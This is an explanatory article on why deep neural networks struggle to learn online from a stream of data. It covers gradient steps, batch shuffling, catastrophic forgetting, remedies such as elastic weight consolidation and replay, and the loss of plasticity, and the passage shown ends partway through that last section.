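# Why online learning is hard in deep neural networks, and what the brain may do differently

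## What online learning is and how deep networks are trained instead

In online learning, a model is updated on each example, or each small group of examples, as it arrives. For most deep neural networks, the layered models behind chatbots, image recognition and machine translation, developers instead gather a very large dataset, train the network on it in random order, and then stop. After that, the network does not change as people use it, even when they correct it.

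Businesses that use such models soon run into this problem. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools) that solve a difficult customer request one day and have to work it out again when the same request comes back the next. The researchers work for a company that builds memory software for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but it follows directly from how developers deploy these models. It is still puzzling, because the basic rule by which a network learns can run on a single example.

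### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. Everything the network learns in training is stored in its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

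The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, stating how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. To lower the loss, training moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

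w ← w − η × g

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient, and η is the step size, or learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

A model with one weight, w = 2, multiplies its input by w, so it answers 6 when the input is 3. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −9. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 2.45 and the answer to 7.35, which is closer to 9. A step size of 0.25 moves w to 4.25 and the answer to 12.75, which is further from 9 than 6 was. Each additional step of that size makes the error a quarter larger, and this growth in error is called divergence.

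In a deep network, most weights affect the loss only through many later layers. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight in one backward pass. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores each layer's output. Then it works backwards from the loss, using the chain rule to turn the gradient at each layer's output into the gradients for that layer's weights and for the previous layer's output. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) reports that Paul Werbos developed the method in 1971, David Parker rediscovered it in 1982, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams later made it widely known.

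### Why developers shuffle the data

Developers want to lower the average loss over the whole dataset, but computing its exact gradient would mean running every example through the network before each update. Instead, they average the gradients from a smaller batch, such as a few hundred examples. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* describes a standard training run on the 1.28 million ImageNet images that makes 450,000 updates with batches of 256. Using the full dataset for each update would take 5,000 times as much computation.

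The shortcut works because the batch is random. If every example is equally likely to be selected, the expected gradient of the batch equals the gradient of the whole dataset. Individual batches deviate from that value, but the errors average to zero, and their mean squared size is V/b, where V is the variance of single-example gradients and b is the number of examples in the batch. In practice, developers shuffle the dataset before each pass and split it into consecutive batches, so the errors largely cancel over a full pass.

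Data in order of arrival lack this property. Suppose a bank's assistant gets many questions about lost cards on Monday and about mortgages on Tuesday. The average gradient over Monday's questions is a good estimate of how to improve at answering questions about lost cards, but a poor one for the bank's questions overall. A larger batch of Monday's questions reduces the noise but not the bias. Only a batch that spans many days would remove the bias, and then the updates would no longer be immediate.

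Training in batches is also faster, because a processor can read the weights from memory once and apply them to many examples in parallel. In a small regression test in the same chapter, a pass through 1,500 examples took 1.8 seconds when they were processed one at a time and 0.02 seconds in batches of 100, and the final loss was nearly the same.

### Train, test, freeze, replace

Developers therefore usually train a model, test it on examples that they kept out of training, freeze its weights, and put the frozen copy into service. Freezing ensures that people use exactly the model that passed the tests. However, *Mind the Gap* (2021) points out that a fixed language model risks becoming outdated between retrainings.

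It is hard to update a trained network with new data. van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that training it only on the new data fails because the network adapts too strongly to them, and that training it further on old and new data together often gives disappointing results too. Practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain from scratch on all the data at regular intervals, despite the expense. For the largest language models, this costs too much to do often. According to the essay *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, developers train a new base model roughly once a year and train it further every few weeks.

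### One correction, five ways to handle it

The term "learning after deployment" is used for several different things, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a clerk asks the bank's assistant for the daily limit on cash withdrawals, and it answers 500 euros. The clerk replies that the limit rose to 800 last month.

The correction is now part of the conversation, so the assistant will use 800 for the rest of that chat even if nobody does anything further. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in its current input without any change to its weights. When the clerk opens a new chat, the answer is 500 again. According to the abstract of *Learning, Fast and Slow*, this kind of adaptation is fast and takes few resources, but typically cannot by itself match the gains from changing the weights.

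The bank could instead correct the policy document and use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input. Every clerk then gets 800, if the search finds the right passage and the model follows it. The model's weights don't change, and new information is kept only if someone writes it down. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent search over about 700 policy documents and had it attempt the same 97 banking tasks four times. Its success rate stayed about the same.

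Periodic retraining puts the correction into the weights, but only after a delay. The developer logs the conversation and trains the next model on data that include it. The answer changes for everyone when that model replaces the old one.

In online learning, the clerk's message triggers one or a few gradient steps, and the model uses the updated weights to answer the next person who asks. This definition covers when and in what order updates happen, but not how they affect everything else in the model.

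Continual learning means learning over a long time from changing data while keeping earlier abilities. After ten thousand corrections, for example, an assistant should still be able to answer questions about mortgages and learn from the next correction. The updates need not be immediate. A developer who trains the same model further every month, and checks each time that it hasn't lost earlier abilities, is doing continual learning without online learning.

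The literature uses these terms more loosely. Van de Ven and colleagues note that "online" typically means that a network is trained on each example only once. By that standard, the main training of many large language models would nearly qualify, since developers often make a single pass through the text, but they shuffle it first, so the model doesn't receive it in order of arrival. "Continual learning" now also covers changes outside a model's weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, count external memory stores and skill libraries as places where it can happen, while Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats the problem as one of managing context. The disagreement is partly about words, but the clerk's case shows that these approaches also differ in who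 benefits, how soon, and for how long.

### A linear model that never stops learning

Online learning is not hard in itself. Engineers have relied on it for decades, with a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960 under the name LMS, for least mean squares. The model is a weighted sum of its inputs. After each example it compares its output with the desired one and corrects every weight at once:

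w ← w + η × (desired output − actual output) × input

This is the gradient step for squared error, and the one-weight example above is a case of it. The rule needs no dataset or shuffling, and the updates can continue indefinitely. Telephone companies used it to cancel echoes on long-distance lines, and Widrow wrote in *On the Statistical Efficiency of LMS Algorithms* (2004) that almost every modem contained it.

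The rule copes with a target that moves, and the theory gives the price exactly. Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*, analysed a case in which the best weights drift at random. Two errors add up. A fast learner follows the noise in individual examples, and this error grows in proportion to the speed of adaptation. A slow learner lags behind the target, and this error shrinks in proportion to the speed. Both grow with the number of weights n, so with speed s the excess error has the form

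n × (A × s + B / s)

where A depends on the noise and B on how fast the target drifts. The sum is smallest at s = √(B/A), the speed at which the two parts are equal. An engineer who knows roughly how noisy and how changeable a line is can set the speed once and leave the filter running.

Online learning is harder in deep networks than in the echo canceller, partly because of the shape of the loss. In a linear model under fixed conditions, the average squared error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, but a deep network's loss has a more complicated shape. Arguably the more important reason is that the echo canceller has nothing to preserve. Once the line has changed, the old weights are useless, and the filter should discard them as fast as the noise allows. The bank's assistant, by contrast, has to change one number and keep nearly everything else.

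### Dynamic evaluation

Online gradient steps can also help neural language models. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, noticed that a frozen model keeps giving a new person's name a very small probability, even when the name keeps appearing in a text. They therefore kept training the model during the test. Each prediction is scored before the model takes one gradient step on the word it was predicting, so the model is never tested on text it has already trained on. This method later became known as dynamic evaluation.

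On newspaper text, it lowered the perplexity of a mixture of three networks from 151 to 128. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) The effect on speech recognition was smaller, and on one test set word errors rose from 15.5% to about 16.3%. Mikolov and colleagues attributed this rise to the sentences in that set not being consecutive, which meant that what the model learned from one didn't help with the next.

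Later tests gave similar results. In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) ran a language model through 100 books in a row. With frozen weights, the model's loss was 2.26 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Updating the weights continuously reduced the loss to 2.23. Also resetting them to their starting values at the beginning of each book reduced it by the same amount again, to 2.20. Without resets, the updated model often did worse than the frozen one just after a change of book, because it had specialised in the earlier books.

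Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, repeated the experiment on current open models, resetting the weights for each document. Updating the weights reduced loss over a book by 5–8% in standard transformers, but by under 1% in models that replace most of their attention layers with a component whose internal state already adapts during reading. On eight benchmarks that require information from earlier in a long document, cutting the text to a short window lowered the frozen models' scores by 6 to 50 points. Updating the weights on the whole document first recovered none of those points. The models had learned style and vocabulary, which help predict the next word but do not supply specific facts, such as a withdrawal limit.

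Dynamic evaluation never became standard practice. An overview on Gwern.net, *Dynamic Evaluation*, attributes this to an emphasis on models that are simple to deploy, on cloud services, and on throughput over quality. The extra computation must also have contributed. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) puts it at more than three times that of ordinary use.

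### Cheap, stable and usable

A deep network that learned online from its users would have to meet three demands at once. First, it would have to use few computing resources per update and per user. One gradient step on one sentence takes little computation, but a service with millions of users would be running such steps all day, and it may need to keep each user's changes separate.

An online update rule would have to be stable, which means avoiding three different failures. The weights may diverge, as in the one-weight example. New learning may destroy old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is rapid and severe. The network may also gradually lose its ability to learn. An update rule can avoid any one of these failures and still cause the others.

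What the model learned would also have to be usable, meaning that the model can apply it and the operator can check and serve it. After the clerk's correction, the assistant should say yes to a customer who wants to withdraw 700 euros, even though nobody mentioned that figure. Someone should be able to find out whether the clerk was right. The changed weights then have to reach the machines that answer customers, and according to Tablan and colleagues, every update requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. Some systems do learn during deployment, including the one that Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) present in *CLaaS*, so these demands can be met in particular settings.

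Preventing forgetting conflicts with frequent updates, because the developer could do it by training on all data so far at every update, but this would take too much computation to do often. It also conflicts with learning new things, an older problem called the stability-plasticity dilemma, which van de Ven and colleagues trace to Stephen Grossberg's work in 1982. A network must be plastic enough to learn new things and stable enough to keep what it has learned, and measures that reduce forgetting often impair new learning. A network with a step size of zero forgets nothing because it learns nothing. A larger step size speeds up learning but also makes larger changes to weights that older abilities use.

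Widrow and Lehr saw one principle behind all the training rules they reviewed, from LMS to backpropagation, which is that a network should take in new information in the way that least disturbs what it already stores. But the gradient for the clerk's correction comes from the loss on that correction alone, which does not rise when the answer about mortgages gets worse.

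## Why learning something new overwrites what was learned before

A short calculation gives the damage that the clerk's correction does to the mortgage answers. Call the old task A and the new one B, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their losses. One gradient step on B changes the weights by −η × g_B. If the step is small, the loss on A becomes

L_A(w − η × g_B) ≈ L_A(w) − η × (g_A · g_B)

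The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies each weight's entry in g_A by its entry in g_B and adds up the results. When the sum is negative, the step on B raises the loss on A, which is called interference. When it is positive, the step also lowers the loss on A, which is called transfer. Ordinary training on B computes only g_B, so it does nothing to prevent a negative sum.

### An example with two weights

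Suppose a linear model with two inputs and two weights has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and its weights are (1, 0). It then trains on the input (1, 1), with a target of 0. The model outputs 1, so the gradient is (1, 1), and a step size of 0.5 removes the error. The weights are now (0.5, −0.5), and the output for the old input has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

At the start of this correction, the model answered the old example perfectly, so that example's gradient was zero and the formula predicts no harm from a tiny step. The harm builds up as the weights change. Halfway through, at weights (0.75, −0.25), the old example's gradient is (−0.25, 0) and the new one's is (0.5, 0.5). Their inner product is −0.125, so the rest of the correction makes the old answer worse.

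The weights (1, −1) answer both inputs correctly, and the model converges to them if training alternates between the two examples. After successive corrections on the new example, the model's answer to the old one is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, so the error halves each time. Similarly, Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a deep network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both when training alternates between them, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting. Shuffling the training data provides this alternation automatically.

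Interference in the linear model depends on how much the inputs overlap. If the new input had been (0, 1), the correction would have changed only the second weight and left the old answer unchanged. But then learning about one input could never help with the other. French (1999) treats this trade-off as central in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the early research: networks generalise because they store all their knowledge in one shared set of weights, and they forget for the same reason. The bank's assistant needs a correction that changes its answer to the customer who wants 700 euros but not to the one who asks about a mortgage.

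### Sequential arithmetic in 1989

Researchers initially expected learning a new task to interfere only mildly with older ones. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that these effects do not mostly cancel out.

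*Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes how McCloskey and Cohen used backpropagation to train a network with 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units on sums such as 1 + 3. When they drew all the problems at random, the network learned them. Then they imitated a school curriculum, training it first on the sums that involve 1 until it made no mistakes, and then only on those that involve 2. After one pass through the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57%, and after two passes it was 30%. According to French, the score fell to 1% within ten learning trials and to zero within 15.

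McCloskey and Cohen found the same with word lists. They trained a network on the task from a 1959 experiment, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The people lost the first list gradually, while the network lost nearly all of it. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and the term is still used.

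Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the arithmetic network and confirmed the collapse. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct ones problems fell from 16 out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. But they also showed that the network had not entirely lost the old sums. When they retrained it on the ones, its score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes, and it relearned them faster than it learned an equally hard set of new problems.

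Hetherington and Seidenberg then changed the schedule, introducing new problems while gradually phasing out old ones, as arithmetic books do. The network still got 91% of the ones problems right after 35 passes without them, during which it had 2,730 trials on other problems. They concluded that the catastrophic forgetting came from separating the training material more strictly than is realistic. This is a fair defence of networks as models of schoolchildren, whose teachers arrange for them to review old material. It helps less with a system that learns from its users, because nobody arranges for customers asking about mortgages on Tuesday to repeat some of Monday's questions about lost cards.

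### Penalties on important weights

One family of remedies leaves the data alone and restrains the weights. The best-known is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (w_i − w*_i)²

Here w*_i is the value of weight i at the end of task A, F_i is an estimate of how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

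The importance F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one runs examples from task A through the network, takes the gradient of the log-probability of the answer, squares each entry, and averages over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images gave a stable estimate for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

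In the two-weight model, the penalty works perfectly for the order of learning described above. The old input was (1, 0), so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty therefore holds the first weight at 1 but lets the second move freely, and training ends at (1, −1).

The penalty fails if the order is reversed. Suppose the model first learns to answer 0 to (1, 1), with weights (0, 0). That answer depends only on the sum of the two weights, but F has one number per weight, so both weights count as important. Training on the other example with λ = 1 then ends at (0.5, 0), where the model answers 0.5 to both inputs and is wrong on each. To let the two weights change freely as long as their changes cancel out, the penalty would need a number for every pair of weights, and a model with a billion weights has about half a quintillion pairs.

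Large language models add further difficulties. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the cost of computing F exactly grows with the number of possible outputs, and a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Which weights are important also changes during training. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on writing summaries and on completing code. The two tasks relied on largely different weights when they trained a separate copy for each, but the important weights overlapped more when they trained one copy on summaries and then on code. This overlap made the second task more likely to change weights that the first one needed.

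### Replay

Replay attacks the cause directly. The developer stores some old examples and mixes them into the new training data, so the update contains g_A as well as g_B. The change in the loss on A is then about

−η × (g_A · g_B + g_A · g_A)

The second product is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so it always works against forgetting.

A small amount of old data can be enough to reduce forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that a model forgets less of its original training text when that text makes up just 1% of the fine-tuning data. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares replay with other remedies on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that learned a series of tasks in sequence. Replay methods could keep 2% of each task's training data. The scores below are averages over all the tasks, measured after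 the model had learned the last one. "Separate directions" refers to O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter (a small set of added weights) and requires the adapters to stay at right angles to one another.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
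| Separate directions (O-LoRA) | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Simple replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| Replay on the FOREVER schedule | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Simple replay beat both methods that keep no old data, although elastic weight consolidation came close on text generation. Feng and colleagues' method replays old examples often at first and then at growing intervals, which it measures by how far the weights have moved. During replay, it also pulls the weights towards their earlier values. It still scored 4.5 to 8.4 points lower than training on everything together.

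Replaying examples from old tasks takes more computation as the number of tasks grows. If the model needs a fixed number of examples from every old task while it learns a new one, the hundredth task requires ninety-nine sets of them. Replay also requires storing old data, and a bank, for example, may not be allowed to keep its customers' conversations. In some kinds of training, stored examples also become less suitable as the model changes. Fallah and colleagues' online system, CLaaS, stores the model's own attempts at a task and learns from each of them repeatedly. With one training algorithm, reusing attempts for up to 25 updates improved results, but a limit of 50 destabilised training because the attempts came from a version of the model that differed too much from the current one. With another algorithm, in which the model learns from its own outputs given extra feedback, training remained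 stable at a limit of 50.

### Separate directions

A developer can also remove from each update the part that would disturb old knowledge. In the two-weight model, the old answer depends on the direction (1, 0). Removing that component from the new gradient (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). A step of size 1 against (0, 1) moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1) without changing the old answer.

Most of the early remedies that French reviews were versions of this idea. French's own trained the network so that only a few hidden units responded strongly to any input, so different inputs used different weights. This reduced forgetting as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns, but such sparse codes made networks worse at generalising to new examples.

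A model can also run out of directions in which its weights can change without disturbing what it has already learned. A model with two weights has only two independent directions, so once it has learned the right outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), any further change to its weights will alter at least one of those outputs. Large networks have far more directions, but an online learner keeps using them up.

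A harder problem is that some old knowledge should be overwritten. Suppose the right answer to (1, 0) changes from 1 to 2. The gradient for the new answer lies entirely in the protected direction, so the method deletes the whole update. The clerk's correction is this kind of case, because the assistant has to stop answering 500 to a question it has seen before. Elastic weight consolidation also resists such a change, and replay keeps training the network on the old limit until somebody removes it from the store. All three methods require some way to identify which knowledge to preserve. In most experiments, the researchers supply a boundary between tasks, at which the method can record the old weights or choose examples to store, but a stream of customer questions has no such boundary.

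### How far the outputs move

These remedies mostly assume that forgetting depends on where the weights end up. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how far the model's outputs move on the new task predicts forgetting better. They began by comparing two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

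Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of training settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best combinations of new skill and retained skill that each method achieved. To measure what the language model retained, they used six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. As the model got better at the new task, its scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

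To find out why, they designed an experiment small enough to run to completion many times. They trained a three-layer network to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. The network could therefore label a 4 correctly by answering 4, or by answering 0 to every even digit, and these solutions differ greatly in how much they change its outputs.

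They measured that distance with the KL divergence, which sums p₀ × ln(p₀/p) over all possible answers, where p₀ is an answer's probability before training and p its probability afterwards. The divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. The measure that reached 58% scaled each change by the weight's Fisher importance to the old task, much as the penalty in elastic weight consolidation does. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

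One experiment suggests that changing a model's outputs less causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the outputs least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Learning what not to say doesn't seem to explain why reinforcement learning preserves old skills. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved them about as well as also training on its mistakes, while training on other people's good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

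A model that samples answers, discards the wrong ones and learns from the rest keeps the relative probabilities it already gave to the correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training ends at the successful solution closest to the starting model. However, their proof uses the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which was a slightly weaker predictor in the small experiment, at 93%. They do not know why a shift in the model's answers on the new task should damage its performance on unrelated old ones, and they did not test the largest models.

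The result is less encouraging for online learning than it looks. Shifting a model from an even split between two acceptable answers to 90% on one of them gives a divergence of about 0.5. If the assistant gives "500" a probability of 99% and must end up giving 99% to "800", the divergence is about 4.5. Any solution must move far from the old outputs, because the old output is the mistake. Reinforcement learning is best suited to skills the model already partly has, because it can only reward answers the model sometimes produces. Here it would also struggle to get started, since the model would produce the right answer once in a hundred attempts.

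### Do larger models forget less?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that research on forgetting focused on small networks for too long, and that scale and pretraining (the first, very broad stage of training) have greatly reduced the problem. Developers train a large language model in stages, first on general text, then on selected text, then on example conversations, and then with reinforcement learning. This would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Lampinen suggests that wider networks suffer less interference partly because the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular, so their inner product in the formula above is closer to zero.

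Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they get larger. They suggested, as *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports, that larger models represent different things in more nearly perpendicular directions. Size without pretraining seems to do little to reduce forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that networks trained from scratch do not benefit from scale in the same way, and Hetherington and Seidenberg got essentially the same collapse with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. The benefit of pretraining is also an old finding. French describes experiments in which it eliminated catastrophic interference in domains with a regular structure.

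Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They fine-tuned language models on a series of instruction-following tasks, and the larger models lost more of their domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Shenfeld and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that scale makes models more robust, while Fallah and colleagues correctly cite it as evidence that scale makes them less robust.

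The studies measured different things. According to *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024), the evidence that scale helps came from pretrained ResNets (a type of image-recognition network) and Transformers. Luo and colleagues instead tested language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, on broad abilities the models had before fine-tuning. Models that start with stronger abilities have more to lose. On a test with four choices per question, guessing scores about 25%, so a small model that scores 27% can lose only about two points, while a larger model that scores 60% can lose 35. This may explain part of Luo's result, though probably not all of it.

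Measuring the loss on the original training text largely avoids this problem, because even a weak model predicts text much better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting* took that approach and found that smaller models lost more, up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. But *CapTrack* (2026) tested many separate capabilities after fine-tuning and found that model size didn't predict the damage to most of them, although smaller models did lose more of their ability to cite sources properly.

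The most important qualification is that the benefit of scale can shrink as models train on more new data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) fine-tuned the Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. Loss on old material rose by 3.1 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms) in the model with 160 million weights, but by 0.10 in the one with 12 billion. However, the larger models had seen far fewer new tokens per weight. When the researchers extended the training, forgetting grew, and they describe it in large models as "deferred rather than absent". *The Importance of Being Lazy* also cites a finding that longer training can cancel the benefit of scale.

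Lampinen is right that interference no longer prevents developers from teaching a large model in stages, and he acknowledges that scale has not eliminated it. But the success of staged training is weak evidence about online learning, because developers choose the order of the stages, mix the data, use large batches, can discard a run that damaged the model, and eventually stop training. If the damage depends on how much new data a model has learned relative to its size, a bigger model can take more corrections before it degrades, but a service that learns from every conversation will keep adding them.

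### What remains in the inner layers

A network that has forgotten a task may still contain most of what it needs to perform it. Researchers test this by freezing the network, recording the activity of an inner layer, and training a simple linear classifier to solve the old task from that activity. Lampinen cites one study in which such classifiers often did fairly well even after the network's own answers had deteriorated. Several other papers he cites suggest that the damage is greatest in the last layers, which turn internal activity into answers, so retraining only those layers can recover the old task relatively easily. The rapid relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw in 1989 is consistent with this, but French notes that later work also found cases where the forgetting was more thorough.

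In language models, *A Deafening Silence* traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the lists of weights that the model uses to compute a score for each token. Every training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probability of all the others. If the new data are computer code, training repeatedly lowers the scores for thousands of ordinary words, and no example raises them again. A change to the update rule that required no extra computation reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% across seven models and mostly left new learning intact.

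So old knowledge is not always completely overwritten. The practical problem remains, because a customer sees only the final answer, and retraining the last layers requires examples of the old task. An operator who kept those examples could have replayed them while the network learned the new task.

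## Why networks gradually lose the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning anything new, even when it gets as much training on each new task as it did on earlier ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It is distinct from forgetting, which lowers performance on old tasks. Replaying every old example would prevent most forgetting, but it would not prevent loss of plasticity.

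The difference between forgetting and losing the ability to learn is clearest when old knowledge is useless. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a four-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits with random labels. One picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and another 0, so the network could only memorise the labels. They then gave the same pictures new random labels, trained the network again, and kept repeating this. The old labels didn't help with the new ones, so forgetting them would do no harm. The network memorised the first set perfectly, but after 50 sets it did no better than guessing.

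In that test the network could no longer fit its training examples. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a second type of plasticity loss, in which the network still trains well but does worse on examples it has not seen.

### Thousands of pairs of pictures

The best-known evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the 1,000 kinds they used allow about half a million pairs. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks do not get harder, so a falling score means that the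 network is learning less well.

The network had three convolutional layers (the standard type for images) followed by three ordinary ones. On the early tasks, it correctly classified up to 88% of the test images. Dohare and colleagues compared it with a linear network, which has no hidden layers. They reset the output layer before every task. The linear network had no other layers, so it started afresh each time and could not decline. By the 2,000th task, the deep network's accuracy had fallen to about the linear network's level, slightly above it with some step sizes and below it with others. Its hidden layers had become almost no help in learning new tasks. The researchers saw the same pattern, usually a rise followed by a long fall, with many other architectures, settings and update rules.

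In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. It kept training on all the earlier kinds, so forgetting them could not explain a loss of accuracy. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to hurt, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. This may be one reason companies that retrain their models often start from scratch.

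### A simulated ant

In reinforcement learning, the data change as the agent's behaviour changes, even if the world stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards using PPO, a standard algorithm also used to train language models. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

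The ant also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. Part of the problem was that the usual settings of Adam, a popular update rule, sometimes produced very large weight changes. Better settings slowed the decline but did not stop it.

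The ant's collapse on an unchanging floor involves both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not learn one again. Amii, the Alberta research institute that supported the work, also points out this failure to relearn. The arithmetic network that Hetherington and Seidenberg studied in 1989 recovered its old sums with a little retraining, but a network that has lost its plasticity may not be able to.

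### Language models

Hernandez-Garcia, the second author of the Nature paper, has since looked for the same effect in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

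At first, more training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently, the smallest after the first round and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The decline was small enough that variation caused by the most recent training language often hid it. The amount of training a model received before it began to decline was proportional to its number of weights to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size increases that amount by about 77%. If this trend continues beyond the tested sizes, a model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens.

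For an online learner, it matters whether the damage depends on the number of tokens or the number of updates. This experiment can't separate the two, because every update used about half a million tokens. If the damage depends on tokens, and a clerk's correction takes 100 of them, it would take 18 billion corrections to match the experiment's 1.8 trillion tokens, far more than a bank's staff would ever make. If it depends on updates, a busy service that updated its model after every message could match the experiment's total of about 3.4 million within days.

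### What changes inside the network

A network trained on a thousand tasks differs from a new one mainly in its weights, so something about the small random weights a new network starts with must make learning easier. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Some units stop responding. In many networks, a unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum becomes negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. Dohare and colleagues trained a network online, one image at a time, on 800 tasks that each scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way, and up to a quarter of the network's units became stuck at zero.

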